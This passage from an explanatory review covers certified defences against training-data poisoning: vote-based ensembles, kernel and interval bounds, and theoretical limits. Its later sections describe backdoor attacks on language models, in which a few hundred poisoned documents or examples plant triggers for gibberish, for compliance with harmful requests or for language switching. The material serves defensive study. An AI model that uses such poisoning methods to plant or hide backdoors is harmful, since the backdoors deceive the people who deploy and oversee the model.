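If ten DPA networks give five votes to class 1, two to class 7 and three to other digits, the radius is (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5, which rounds down to 1. With d = 2, there are 20 networks, and the same vote shares give ten votes to class 1 and four to class 7. If the networks form a ring in which each part of the data goes to two neighbours, and every second network votes for 1, then no part goes to two networks that both vote for 1, so Δⱼ is at most 2 + 1 = 3. Two changes narrow the gap by at most 6, which at worst produces a tie that class 1 wins, so the radius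 is 2. A less favourable arrangement would give a smaller gain or none.

In 2022, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy over DPA by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, with the same ordinary accuracy. It requires d times as much computation as DPA in both training and prediction. With k = 250 and d = 32, a defender would have to train 8,000 networks. At DPA's 0.58 minutes per network, this would take about 77 hours, compared with 2.4 hours for DPA's 250 networks.

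### A second vote between the top two classes

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) presents an improvement that takes less compute and changes only how the defender counts the votes. DPA ignores a network that votes for neither of the two leading classes, even though the network produces a score for both. In Run-Off Election, each network first votes for its top class. Then every network votes again, for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher.

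Suppose 100 networks give 45 votes to class 1, 40 to class 7 and 15 to class 9. DPA certifies a radius of (45 − 40)/2 = 2.5, rounded down to 2. If 12 of the 15 networks that voted for class 9 give class 1 a higher score than class 7, class 1 wins the second round by 57 to 43. Seven networks could then switch from class 1 to class 7 and leave a 50–50 tie, which still goes to class 1.

The certificate is harder to calculate than DPA's because the attacker has several ways to win:

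- They can make 7 beat 1 in the second round. In the example, this takes eight changed networks.
- They can push 1 out of the top two, so that it never reaches the second round. Both 7 and 9 must then overtake it. Class 9 trails by 30 votes, so this takes 16 changes.
- They can get 9 into the second round in place of 7 and have it beat 1 there. Moving votes from 7 to 9 until 9 is ahead takes 13 changes, and winning the second round may take more.

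Any successful attack needs at least eight changes, so the certified radius is 7. In general, Rezaei and colleagues bound the number of changes needed to alter the outcome of each round and take the smaller bound. The hardest case is when two rivals must both overtake the winner. When a network switches its vote from the winner to one rival, the winner's lead shrinks by two votes over that rival and by one over the other, so the attacker has to divide the changes between them. For DPA, Rezaei and colleagues find the best division with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers for smaller gaps.

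In 2023, adding the second vote to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.79 percentage points on MNIST, 4.73 on CIFAR-10 and 3.54 on GTSRB. In some cases, DPA with a second vote beat plain Finite Aggregation with about 1/32 of the training. Ordinary accuracy can fall slightly, because a network's ranking of two classes below its top prediction is less reliable than the top prediction itself. With only two classes, the second vote repeats the first and so has no effect.

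Improving the networks brought a larger gain than the second vote. Rezaei and colleagues also tested a version of DPA that uses extra training to produce better base classifiers. With the second vote added, this version certified up to 27 percentage points more than Finite Aggregation, but less than four points more than the same networks without the second vote.

### Counting how many flips each network withstands

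DPA, Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election all assume that one changed example is enough to control a network's vote. In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues dropped this assumption for label flips. For every network and class, their method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many labels the attacker must flip to make the network vote for that class. It then finds the fewest flips that would overturn the overall vote.

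Suppose four of five networks vote for class 1 and one votes for class 7, with ties going to class 1. The attacker has to switch two networks, so the vote count alone certifies the prediction against one flip. If the four networks need 3, 5, 8 and 10 flips to switch to class 7, the smallest successful attack takes 3 + 5 = 8 flips, and the certificate covers up to 7 flips.

With more than two classes, an attacker who wants rival c′ to overtake the winner c can change a network's vote in three ways. Switching it from c to c′ narrows the gap by two votes. Switching it from c to a third class narrows the gap by only one but may take fewer flips. Switching it from a third class to c′ also narrows the gap by one. The attacker chooses one of these changes or none for each network, aiming to close the gap with the fewest flips. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, which dynamic programming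 solves in time proportional to the square of the number of networks. The defender repeats the calculation for every rival, takes the lowest total and subtracts one.

The calculation is much faster because it requires c′ to overtake only c, not every other class. It is also exact, because if a third class ends up with the most votes, the same flips are an attack in favour of that class, which the defender's minimum over all rivals already includes.

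#### Pricing a vote

The defender still needs to know how many flips each network withstands, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate for very wide networks. As its layers get wider, a network trained by gradient descent behaves more and more like a kernel method, a classifier that weights each training example by its similarity to the test input. The neural tangent kernel measures this similarity by comparing how the two inputs affect the network's parameters.

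Take two classes with labels coded as −1 and 1. If the training procedure penalizes complex models strongly enough, the prediction is the sign of

Q₁y₁ + Q₂y₂ + … + Qₙyₙ,

where yᵢ is the label of training example i and the weight Qᵢ depends only on the images. This is the same kind of sum that Rosenfeld and colleagues used for their linear classifier. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so the best attack flips the labels with the largest terms in favour of the prediction. If the terms are 5, 4, 2, 1 and −2, the sum is 10. Flipping the first label brings it to 0, and flipping the second brings it to −8, so the attacker needs two flips. Sorting the terms is enough to find the exact number.

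With more classes, there is no known fast way to find the exact number of flips that leads to one particular class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound instead, and in their experiments the two were nearly equal. The lower bound is safe to use in a certificate.

#### Fewer parts, more flips

On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 label flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, which is the 26.5% gain reported earlier. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Each network in the small ensembles learned from thousands of labels, so flipping one had little effect. With 1,000 parts, each network had only about 50 labels, and the certificate was hardly better than DPA's vote count.

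These results depend on strong regularization, the penalty on complex models. With weak regularization, a few flips could change a network's prediction even if its part of the training data was large, and the median on CIFAR-10 rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. The trend reversed at a penalty strength somewhere between 1 and 5, and the headline result used 100.

The 26.5% gain also compares two medians from the same type of base classifier, and the larger of them is still below the best earlier result. In 2020, Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA reached a higher median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 parts and a different classifier. Their figure is also stricter because it counts all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only the correctly classified ones.

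Not splitting the data sometimes worked even better. A single wide network on CIFAR-10 still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas SS-DPA with 1,000 parts can't certify any prediction beyond 500. In telling 1s from 7s, a single network still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore ask whether splitting the data makes a model more or less robust.

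Training fewer networks takes less computation, but calculating a certificate takes longer than counting votes. On CIFAR-10, the calculation took about 5 seconds per image with 50 parts and just under 2 minutes with 500. On MNIST, it took up to about 4 minutes.

EnsembleCert has been shown to work only against label flips, with trusted images and features. Its calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. With high probability, the output of a real network of width w differs from the infinite-width output by an amount on the order of ln(w)/√w. The certificate doesn't account for this difference, so it is approximate for a real network. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe DPA, Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election as the state of the art against insertions, deletions and altered images.

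### Bounding a single training run

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) trains one ordinary network, so it needs neither an ensemble nor infinite width. It keeps track of every set of parameters that the attacker could have caused by storing, for each parameter, an interval that is certain to contain its value.

The intervals start with zero width because the attacker can't influence the starting parameters. At each step, the defender calculates the range of gradients that every example could produce, given the current intervals. If the attacker can replace up to n examples with anything they like, the defender also clips every entry of every gradient to lie between −κ and κ. For a batch of b examples, the largest possible average gradient is then

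(the sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ)/b.

The smallest possible average follows in the same way, and the two together give the new interval for the parameter.

Suppose a batch of four examples has gradients 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for one parameter, the attacker can replace one example, and κ = 1. The true average is 0.05. The attacker can raise it to (0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.325 by replacing the smallest gradient, or lower it to (0.1 + 0 − 0.1 − 1)/4 = −0.25 by replacing the largest. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter's interval is 0.0575 wide after one step. The interval grows faster at the next step because the gradients are then uncertain too.

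After training, the defender runs the test input through the network with intervals in place of parameters. As with CROWN-IBP, the defender certifies the prediction if the predicted class still ranks first with the least favourable scores. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't change the order of the training examples, the starting parameters or settings such as the learning rate.

This typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, and the defender stores only one network. On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues calculated certificates against label flips in a few seconds. They reported that DPA with 3,000 networks takes about 20 hours, although Levine and Feizi's own timings imply about 8 hours for the label-flip version. DPA certified more images at every attack size in the comparison.

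#### Where the bounds become loose

The intervals can be much wider than the true range of parameters. The calculation lets the attacker replace a different set of examples for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose one set for all of them. It also lets the attacker replace n examples in every batch, even if they control only n in the whole dataset. The excess width accumulates during training, so longer runs give looser bounds. The bounds are also looser for wider or deeper networks, and for smaller batches, where n examples make up a larger share of each batch. The intervals are loose, too, for the loss function that developers normally use with more than two classes. For the MNIST comparison, Sosnin and colleagues first reduced each image to 32 features.

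A more exact method shows how much the intervals overestimate. Sosnin and colleagues trained a model with 10 parameters on 128 points and allowed the attacker to flip one label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds, and the widths of its final intervals added up to 339.7. The more exact method, which encodes the whole training run as one optimization problem, reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. The time needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with their size, so this method is impractical for large networks.

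The bounds are more useful when the defender trains only the last layers of an existing network. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues took a network trained to recognize diseased retinas and fine-tuned its final layer on images of another disease. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 6,000 images in each batch. The guarantee assumes the original network is clean.

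Bounds on a single run can also provide the number of flips each classifier is guaranteed to withstand, which EnsembleCert needs. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with small ensembles of ordinary, finite-width linear classifiers, raising the number of flips one at a time until the bounds no longer guaranteed each classifier's answer. This certified clearly more images than counting votes did, without relying on the infinite-width approximation. The repeated calculations were so slow that they tested only a few parts.

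## Why do the guarantees fail when much of the data is corrupted?

Most of the certificates described so far cover attacks on less than 1% of the training data, and those for photographs usually cover far less. The proofs are still correct when the attack is larger, but the defender has to split the data into more parts or add more noise to certify against it, and eventually the base classifiers can no longer learn the task.

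### The limit for splitting

Suppose the attacker inserts or deletes a number of examples equal to a share e of the training set, which has N examples. In DPA, a vote of k networks certifies at most k/2 changes even if it is unanimous, because switching half of the networks produces a tie. To cover eN changes, the defender therefore needs

k ≥ 2eN,

and the average network trains on no more than

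N/k ≤ 1/(2e)

examples. N has dropped out, so collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same. The rule k > 2m limits the blocks of median-of-means in the same way.

In practice, the limit on the number of examples per network is lower. An altered image usually changes two networks, which halves it. If the vote is 80% to 20% instead of unanimous, the lead is only 60% of the votes, which lowers the limit by 40%.

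| Corruption ratio | Examples per network, unanimous vote | Same, if the attacker alters images | Same, inserted images and an 80–20 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 250 | 300 |
| 1% | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

At 5% corruption, a network trained to recognize ten digits has one example of each digit on average. At 10%, a typical network has no example of at least half the digits. Tasks with more classes run short of examples at lower corruption ratios. GTSRB has 43 kinds of traffic sign, which is more than the number of examples per network once the ratio exceeds 1.2%. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the threshold is 0.05%.

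In 2020, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against attacks on about 0.85% of the training set for MNIST, 0.05% for GTSRB and 0.018% for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's classes take far more examples to learn than MNIST's digits. If every network needs 1,000 examples, no vote among the networks can certify an image against poisoning of more than 0.05% of the training set. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) write in the revised text of *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* that the best later result they knew of, from Finite Aggregation in 2022, certified 16% of CIFAR-10 test images against 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the training set.

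Bagging, which trains each network on a random sample of the data, has a similar limit. Under Jia and colleagues' condition, even a unanimous vote can be certified only if more than half of the samples contain no altered examples. Each sample can therefore hold at most 68 examples when 1% of the data is corrupted, and at most 6 when 10% is corrupted.

### The limit for added noise

With two classes, RAB's condition for the same trigger δ on r training images is

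‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA)/√r, or equivalently r < (σΦ⁻¹(pA)/‖δ‖)².

Weber and colleagues used triggers with an L2 norm of 0.1 and an error rate of 0.001. The best possible case is a unanimous vote of all N models, which gives a lower bound on pA of 0.001^(1/N). For MNIST, with 1,000 models and σ = 0.5,

pA = 0.001^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.9931, Φ⁻¹(pA) ≈ 2.463,

r < (0.5 × 2.463/0.1)² ≈ 151.7.

The certificate can therefore cover at most 151 poisoned images. The same steps give the other rows of the table, and the last column repeats the calculation with a lower bound of 0.9 on pA.

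| Dataset | σ | Models | Φ⁻¹(pA), unanimous vote | Most poisoned images, unanimous vote | Most poisoned images, pA = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2.463 | 151 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2.463 | 24 | 6 |
| ImageNette | 0.2 | 200 | 1.826 | 13 | 6 |

These limits are numbers of images, so the fraction of the data they cover depends on the size of the dataset. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned on only 60 MNIST images, so a certificate could in principle cover this faint trigger on all of them. On CIFAR-10, it could cover the trigger on 24 of 50 images. However, 151 images are only 0.25% of the full MNIST training set.

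If the attacker poisons a fixed share e of the images, the attack becomes harder for RAB to cover as the dataset grows, because the attack's size is √(eN)·‖δ‖. Covering the same faint trigger on 1% of 60,000 images takes a σ of about 1, which is the full range from black to white. Covering it on 10% takes a σ of about 3.1.

The limit is lower for stronger triggers, because r falls with the square of the trigger's norm. The white two-by-two square has a norm of 2, so at σ = 0.5 the certificate can't cover it even if it appears in only one training image. Training 100 times as many models would raise the MNIST limit for the faint trigger only from 151 to about 360.

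### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Both limits come from particular proofs, and a different proof might do better. The rule of 1/(2e) already doesn't apply to methods that calculate how far a change can move each network, though their bounds become loose in other ways. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit for every possible defence. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a test input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N.

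For example, suppose that 1% of the training images show a 7 with a bar through its stem, and that the other images don't help a learner recognize one. A learner needs roughly 100 images before it is likely to see a barred 7. If an attacker relabels those barred 7s as 1s, every barred 7 in the dataset is labelled 1, so no learner that relies on the data can recover the right answer.

The formal version considers one test input x₀ with most likely label y₀. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learner returns y₀ with at least a fixed probability τ. Then, for every plausible learner and every N, there is an attack that

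- inserts and deletes at most Θ(1/n)·N examples on average, where Θ hides a constant factor, and
- reduces the probability of y₀ to 1/|Y| or less, where |Y| is the number of classes.

The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data. The word "plausible" excludes learners that ignore the training data, such as one that always answers 7 and so can't be poisoned.

Wang and colleagues support the conjecture with an argument about telling two distributions apart. Suppose the two distributions call for different labels on x₀, and the probability of any event differs between them by at most δ. A learner must work out which distribution its data came from, and n examples can give it an advantage of at most nδ, so it needs at least τ/δ examples. An attacker can make data from one distribution look exactly like data from the other by replacing a fraction δ of the examples on average. A smaller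 δ therefore means that the learner needs more data and the attacker can change a smaller share of it.

They analyse three kinds of task in detail:

| Task | Clean examples needed, at least on the order of | Share of the data an attacker needs to change, at most on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Naming k groups of inputs, each with its own label | k | 1/k |
| Memorizing the labels of m unrelated inputs | m | 1/m |
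| Separating k classes that form round Gaussian clouds | k/Δ | Δ/k |

In the first task, the grouping of the inputs is already known, and the learner has only to match labels to groups. The attacker swaps two labels wherever they occur. In the second task, nothing learned about one input helps with another, so the attacker relabels only the copies of x₀. In the third task, Δ is the largest difference in the probability of any event between a cloud and a copy of it shifted by a distance g, where g is how much farther x₀ lies from the second-nearest class centre than from the nearest. Δ is small when x₀ lies near the boundary between two classes. If x₀ is 0.2 standard deviations closer to the nearest centre than to the next one, Δ is about 8%. With ten classes, the attacker then needs to change on the order of 0.8% of the data.

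#### Where labels are noisy

The Gaussian result supports the conjecture less than the table suggests, because k/Δ is only a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs. In a simpler task, if 51% of the training examples for some input have the label 7 and 49% have the label 1, a learner needs about 1,100 examples to identify the more common label with 75% reliability. With a million examples, N/n is about 900, yet a simple majority over all the labels stays correct after almost 10,000 labels are flipped. The ratio between these numbers grows as the split gets closer to even, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture is more convincing for tasks in which each input has one clear label.

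### Why DPA might be close to optimal

If the conjecture holds, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Suppose a learner trained on n examples gives the right answer with a lead of τ over any other answer. The defender makes N/n parts of n examples each. The right answer then leads by about τN/n votes, and the certified radius is about

τN/(2n),

which is proportional to the conjectured maximum of N/n. The constant is unknown, so the conjecture doesn't give a maximum number of poisoned images for MNIST or any other real dataset.

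The argument also requires the most data-efficient learner, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues showed that DPA's could be improved. They trained its networks with a stronger form of data augmentation, which generates altered copies of the training images. The networks matched the originals' accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on GTSRB. The training set could therefore be split into more parts, and at similar certified accuracy the tolerated attack size roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. Augmentation may not explain the whole gain, because the new networks also trained for three to five times as many passes through the data, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. Even if the 2020 median of nine changes on CIFAR-10 doubled, it would be below 0.04% of the training set.

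Nearest-neighbour defences had looked like a counterexample because, in published tests, they tolerated much larger attacks than DPA if the defender accepted low accuracy. Wang and colleagues reasoned that such a defence must contain a more data-efficient learner. They extracted one that compares images by the directions of their edges and takes a vote among all training images within a fixed distance. With this learner as its base classifier, DPA was about as robust as the nearest-neighbour methods.

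The conjecture concerns an attacker who wants to cause one particular mistake. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may be too pessimistic about attackers who can only insert examples and want to raise the overall error rate. Poisoned examples that change one prediction may not change another, so a single poisoned dataset can't necessarily cause every mistake at once. The conjecture also describes the best defence, whose tolerance grows with N. Ordinary training can be a much weaker defence, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found little benefit from adding clean data.

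### What is proved for every learner

Proved results about average error support the same conclusion. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees both the training set and the test example before changing a share η of the training data. The learner tries to match the best classifier in some family. The paper measures the family's size by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

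Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022 that when some classifier in the family makes no mistakes on clean data, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη, where d is the family's VC dimension and η is the corruption ratio. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the unavoidable error beyond that of the best classifier is proportional to √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, if d is 10 and η is 0.1%, the error is 1% in the first case and the extra error is 10% in the second. If η is 1%, the figures are 10% and 32%.

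The factor d appears because the attacker can concentrate on one input. Suppose the data consist of d unrelated inputs, each making up a fraction 1/d of the examples. An attacker who directs all the corruption at the target input can replace a fraction dη of its examples, which is all of them when η = 1/d.

The proof of the second result starts from coin tosses. The learner sees 10,000 tosses of a coin and has to predict one more, whose result the attacker already knows. If the coin is fair, the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so the attacker can make the wrong side the majority by changing about 100 tosses. A learner that predicts the majority side is then wrong almost every time, compared with half the time without an attack.

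Hanneke and colleagues showed that every deterministic learner has this weakness. A randomized learner can avoid it by answering "heads" with a probability that rises gradually with the share of heads, so that changing 1% of the tosses changes the probability only a little. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that randomization can work even if the attacker sees the random numbers in advance. DPA is deterministic, so it can't guarantee low average error on such tasks. Its certificates are still valid, but the certified radius is close to zero for inputs with nearly tied votes.

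More data doesn't remove the error of √(dη). For every learner, Chornomaz and colleagues construct a single distribution on which an attacker can cause an error of this order at arbitrarily large dataset sizes.

### When half of the data is hostile

If an attacker can corrupt half the training data, no learning method can reliably return the right classifier. Suppose a training set contains two equally large collections of handwritten 1s and 7s that differ only in their labels. In one collection every 1 is labelled 1, and in the other every 1 is labelled 7. An attacker could have contributed either collection, and nothing in the data shows which is genuine.

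In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) use an argument of this kind to motivate list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008. A list-decodable method returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. Formally, a problem is (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which has an error of at most ε. For the two collections of digits, the list would contain two classifiers with opposite labels.

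If only a share h of the data is genuine, the attacker can use the rest to build about 1/h − 1 equally large imitations of it. With 10% genuine data, the attacker can build nine, so the algorithm needs a list of about ten candidate estimates. A short list can be enough because bad data that resemble the genuine data can't move the estimate far, and bad data that look very different form a separate cluster, which the algorithm can treat as another candidate.

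For estimating a mean, Charikar and colleagues guarantee that at least one entry in the list has an error of about σ/√h, up to logarithmic factors, even in many dimensions. If 10% of the data is genuine (h = 0.1), this error is about 3.2σ, ignoring constants. Their general method requires a convex loss function, so it covers many linear classifiers but not neural networks.

A defender who needs one answer can use a little trusted data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model and expect on the order of log(m) trusted examples to be enough to choose among m candidates. In the digit example, one image known to be a 7 will usually distinguish the two classifiers. Conversely, if k trusted examples are enough to learn a task, the defender can build a list by drawing many groups of k from the untrusted data and computing an answer from each. With 10% genuine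 data and k = 3, about one group in 1,000 is entirely genuine, so a list of a few thousand answers very probably includes a good one.

The trusted examples select a candidate but can't make it more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so the final estimate also had a large error. A list also guarantees less than a certificate, because it ensures that one of its models is good but doesn't guarantee the prediction for a given image.

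### How 5,952 label flips can be harmless

Levine and Feizi's certificate for distinguishing 1s from 7s seems to contradict all these limits, because it covers 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. They report that Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothing method had certified at most 2,000 flips on the same task, with certified accuracy below 70%.

Their method uses the smallest possible parts, with one label for each base classifier. It first divides the training images into two clusters by their pixel values, ignoring the labels. One cluster contains mostly 1s and the other mostly 7s. If the test image falls in the same cluster as a base classifier's one labelled image, the classifier returns that image's label. Otherwise it returns the other label.

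The vote therefore decides only which cluster gets which name. A radius of 5,952 implies that 12,456 base classifiers name the clusters correctly and 551 swap the names. After 5,952 flips, the correct naming still leads by 6,504 votes to 6,503, and one more flip reverses the result. Every test image has the same certified radius, including the 4.5% that the method gets wrong because they fall in the wrong cluster.

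One correct label is enough to name both clusters, so n is close to 1, and the conjecture allows a defence to tolerate an attack on a large share of the data. The limit of 1/(2e) also fits, since it falls to one example per network only at a corruption ratio of 50%. This task, the first in Wang and colleagues' table, has two groups. With ten, the tolerance would be much lower. Even if clustering separated the ten digits perfectly into equal groups, an attacker could change the label given to one digit by flipping half of the labels in its group, which is 5% of all labels.

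All of this assumes that the images can be trusted. The method separates 1s from 7s almost entirely based on the images, so an attacker who could insert or alter them could move the clusters, and the certificate doesn't cover such an attack, however small.

### Attacks far beyond the certificate

When an attack exceeds the certified radius, the proof no longer applies, but the defence may still work. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen et al., August 2026) tested DPA against this kind of attack. The study concerns open radio access networks, in which machine-learning programs from different vendors help control the equipment and an attacker may be able to tamper with the training data, but the test used CIFAR-10 photographs.

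In the experiment, the data was split into 15 parts, because using more parts reduced accuracy too much. Targeted misclassification is the share of images from the attacked class that the model normally gets right but gets wrong once the attack takes effect. It stayed below 1% at poisoning rates up to 15%, then rose to 28% at a poisoning rate of 40%. Ordinary accuracy was about 80% throughout.

With 15 networks, even a unanimous vote can certify a prediction against at most seven insertions or deletions, or 0.014% of the training set. The poisoning rates are less clear, because Losada and colleagues describe them as shares of the dataset but used attack code from Jin and colleagues, who measure poisoning as a share of the class the attacker wants the model to misclassify. If Losada and colleagues kept that definition, a rate of 15% means 750 of the 50,000 images, or 1.5%, and a rate of 40%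 means 2,000 images, or 4%.

Even the smaller number, 750 altered images, is an attack of size 1,500, more than 200 times the largest radius the certificate can give. The proof relies on most networks receiving no poisoned images, but here every network would receive about 50. The error rate was probably low because 50 examples were too few for a network to learn the trigger reliably. Wang and Feizi saw the same pattern on ImageNet64×64, where splitting the data stopped a backdoor until the attacker added enough poisoned images.

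A low error rate under DPA also means little if the attack rarely works without a defence. When Jin and colleagues poisoned 5% of a class and used no defence, the attack succeeded on between 1.4% and 81.7% of images, depending on the pair of classes and the trigger.

Losada and colleagues could have obtained larger certificates by using more parts. With 500 parts, a certificate could cover at most 250 changes, or 0.5% of the training set. But accuracy was only about 50%, and the run used over 200 watt-hours more energy than with 15 parts.

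Jin and colleagues' own defence has a theorem that reaches almost to one half, at the price of assumptions about the attack. The defender trains models on subsets of the data and groups together examples that help a model to predict one another. Each group then votes on whether the others are clean, with a weight equal to its size. The theorem guarantees that this identifies the clean groups if

- more than half of the data are clean,
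- no group mixes clean and poisoned examples, and
- a model trained on clean examples does better than chance on other clean examples but no better than chance on poisoned ones.

Unlike a certificate, the theorem doesn't cover every attack of a given size, because an attacker may be able to violate the last two conditions. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the defence reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 50 of 55 scenarios when 5% of the class was poisoned, and in 36 of 55 when 20% was. An attacker who knew the defence and chose which images to poison accordingly still failed in 20 of 24 scenarios.

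### Who can corrupt that much data?

An outsider who contributes to a web-scale dataset rarely controls a large share of it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies mostly assumed a poisoning ratio of 5% or lower, because an outsider has to avoid alerting the model's builder. Even 5% would be far more poisoning than DPA's certificates cover for photographs.

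A small share of the whole dataset can also be a large share of the data on one subject. Some traffic signs in GTSRB have only about 150 training images out of tens of thousands. An attacker who controls well under 1% of the data could contribute more images of a rare sign than all honest contributors combined. Small fine-tuning datasets are vulnerable in the same way, since a few dozen examples may be most of the data.

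Das and colleagues consider a malicious model builder who fine-tunes a language model to give biased answers on some topic, then shares it on a public platform such as Hugging Face. The builder can poison any share of the training data, up to all of it, and can change the training procedure. Certified training does not protect people who download such a model, because the proofs assume that the defender, not the attacker, splits the data or adds the noise during training.

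## Can language models be given such guarantees?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers pretrain it on a huge collection of documents, mostly from the public web, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can poison the data for either stage. Researchers have certified models against poisoned fine-tuning data, but pretraining is much harder to protect by splitting the data, because a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

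### 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, but some of the smaller models were trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers randomly distributed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and trained each configuration with three random seeds.

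Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

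With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and was not protected by it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

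The pretraining result covers simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor that makes an agent take harmful actions in particular circumstances might need more documents. The attack also has to survive training after pretraining, and the experiments suggest that it may not. In one test, the researchers took a model with the language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero. But other researchers have found backdoors that persisted through safety training, particularly in larger models.

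### Splitting the pretraining data

A unanimous vote of k networks in DPA covers at most k/2 insertions, so certifying a model against 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 parts. For the 13-billion-parameter model, each part would hold

260 billion / 500 = 0.52 billion tokens,

which is enough for a network of about 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest model in the experiments was more than 20 times that size.

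The poisoned documents are a tiny share of the text, but this doesn't help the defender. The attacker can send each one to a different part, so the vote has to withstand 250 changed networks however much clean text there is. The calculation also assumes a favourable case, in which the attacker only adds documents and the vote is unanimous. If the attacker edits 250 existing web pages instead, each edit can change two parts, and the defender needs 1,000 networks of 13 million parameters each. If the attacker adds documents but the vote is 80% to 20%, the defender needs 834 networks of about 16 million parameters each.

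The main obstacle is that each of the 500 networks is trained on too little text to become a capable model, and voting can't supply knowledge that nearly all of them lack. Computation is a smaller obstacle. Five hundred networks of 26 million parameters have 13 billion parameters in total, so running them all takes roughly as much arithmetic per token as running the one large model.

More data helps when the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, but not when the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. With 10 trillion tokens, each of the 500 networks could have a billion parameters. But the same data could train a single model of 500 billion parameters, so the certificate would still require the developer to use networks 1/500 that size.

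The ensemble would probably resist much larger attacks than it could certify. If a network of 26 million parameters also needs about 250 poisoned documents to learn the backdoor, an attacker would have to place that many in each of 251 parts, or 62,750 in total. But nobody has shown that the figure of 250 holds for such small networks, and an attacker might find text that works with fewer documents than random gibberish does.

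Certifying only the fine-tuning stage avoids the problem. Every network can then start from the same capable pretrained model, provided the defender trusts it.

### From one label to a whole text

Even for fine-tuning, a classifier's certificate doesn't carry over directly to generated text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives two reasons.

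The first is that each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose an ensemble writes "Add 2.3 g of copper sulphate". The vote for "Add" has a certified radius of 2, and the vote for "2.3" has a radius of 10. An attack of size 3 might change "Add" to "Pipette". The networks would then be voting on how to continue a different sentence, so the radius of 10 would no longer apply.

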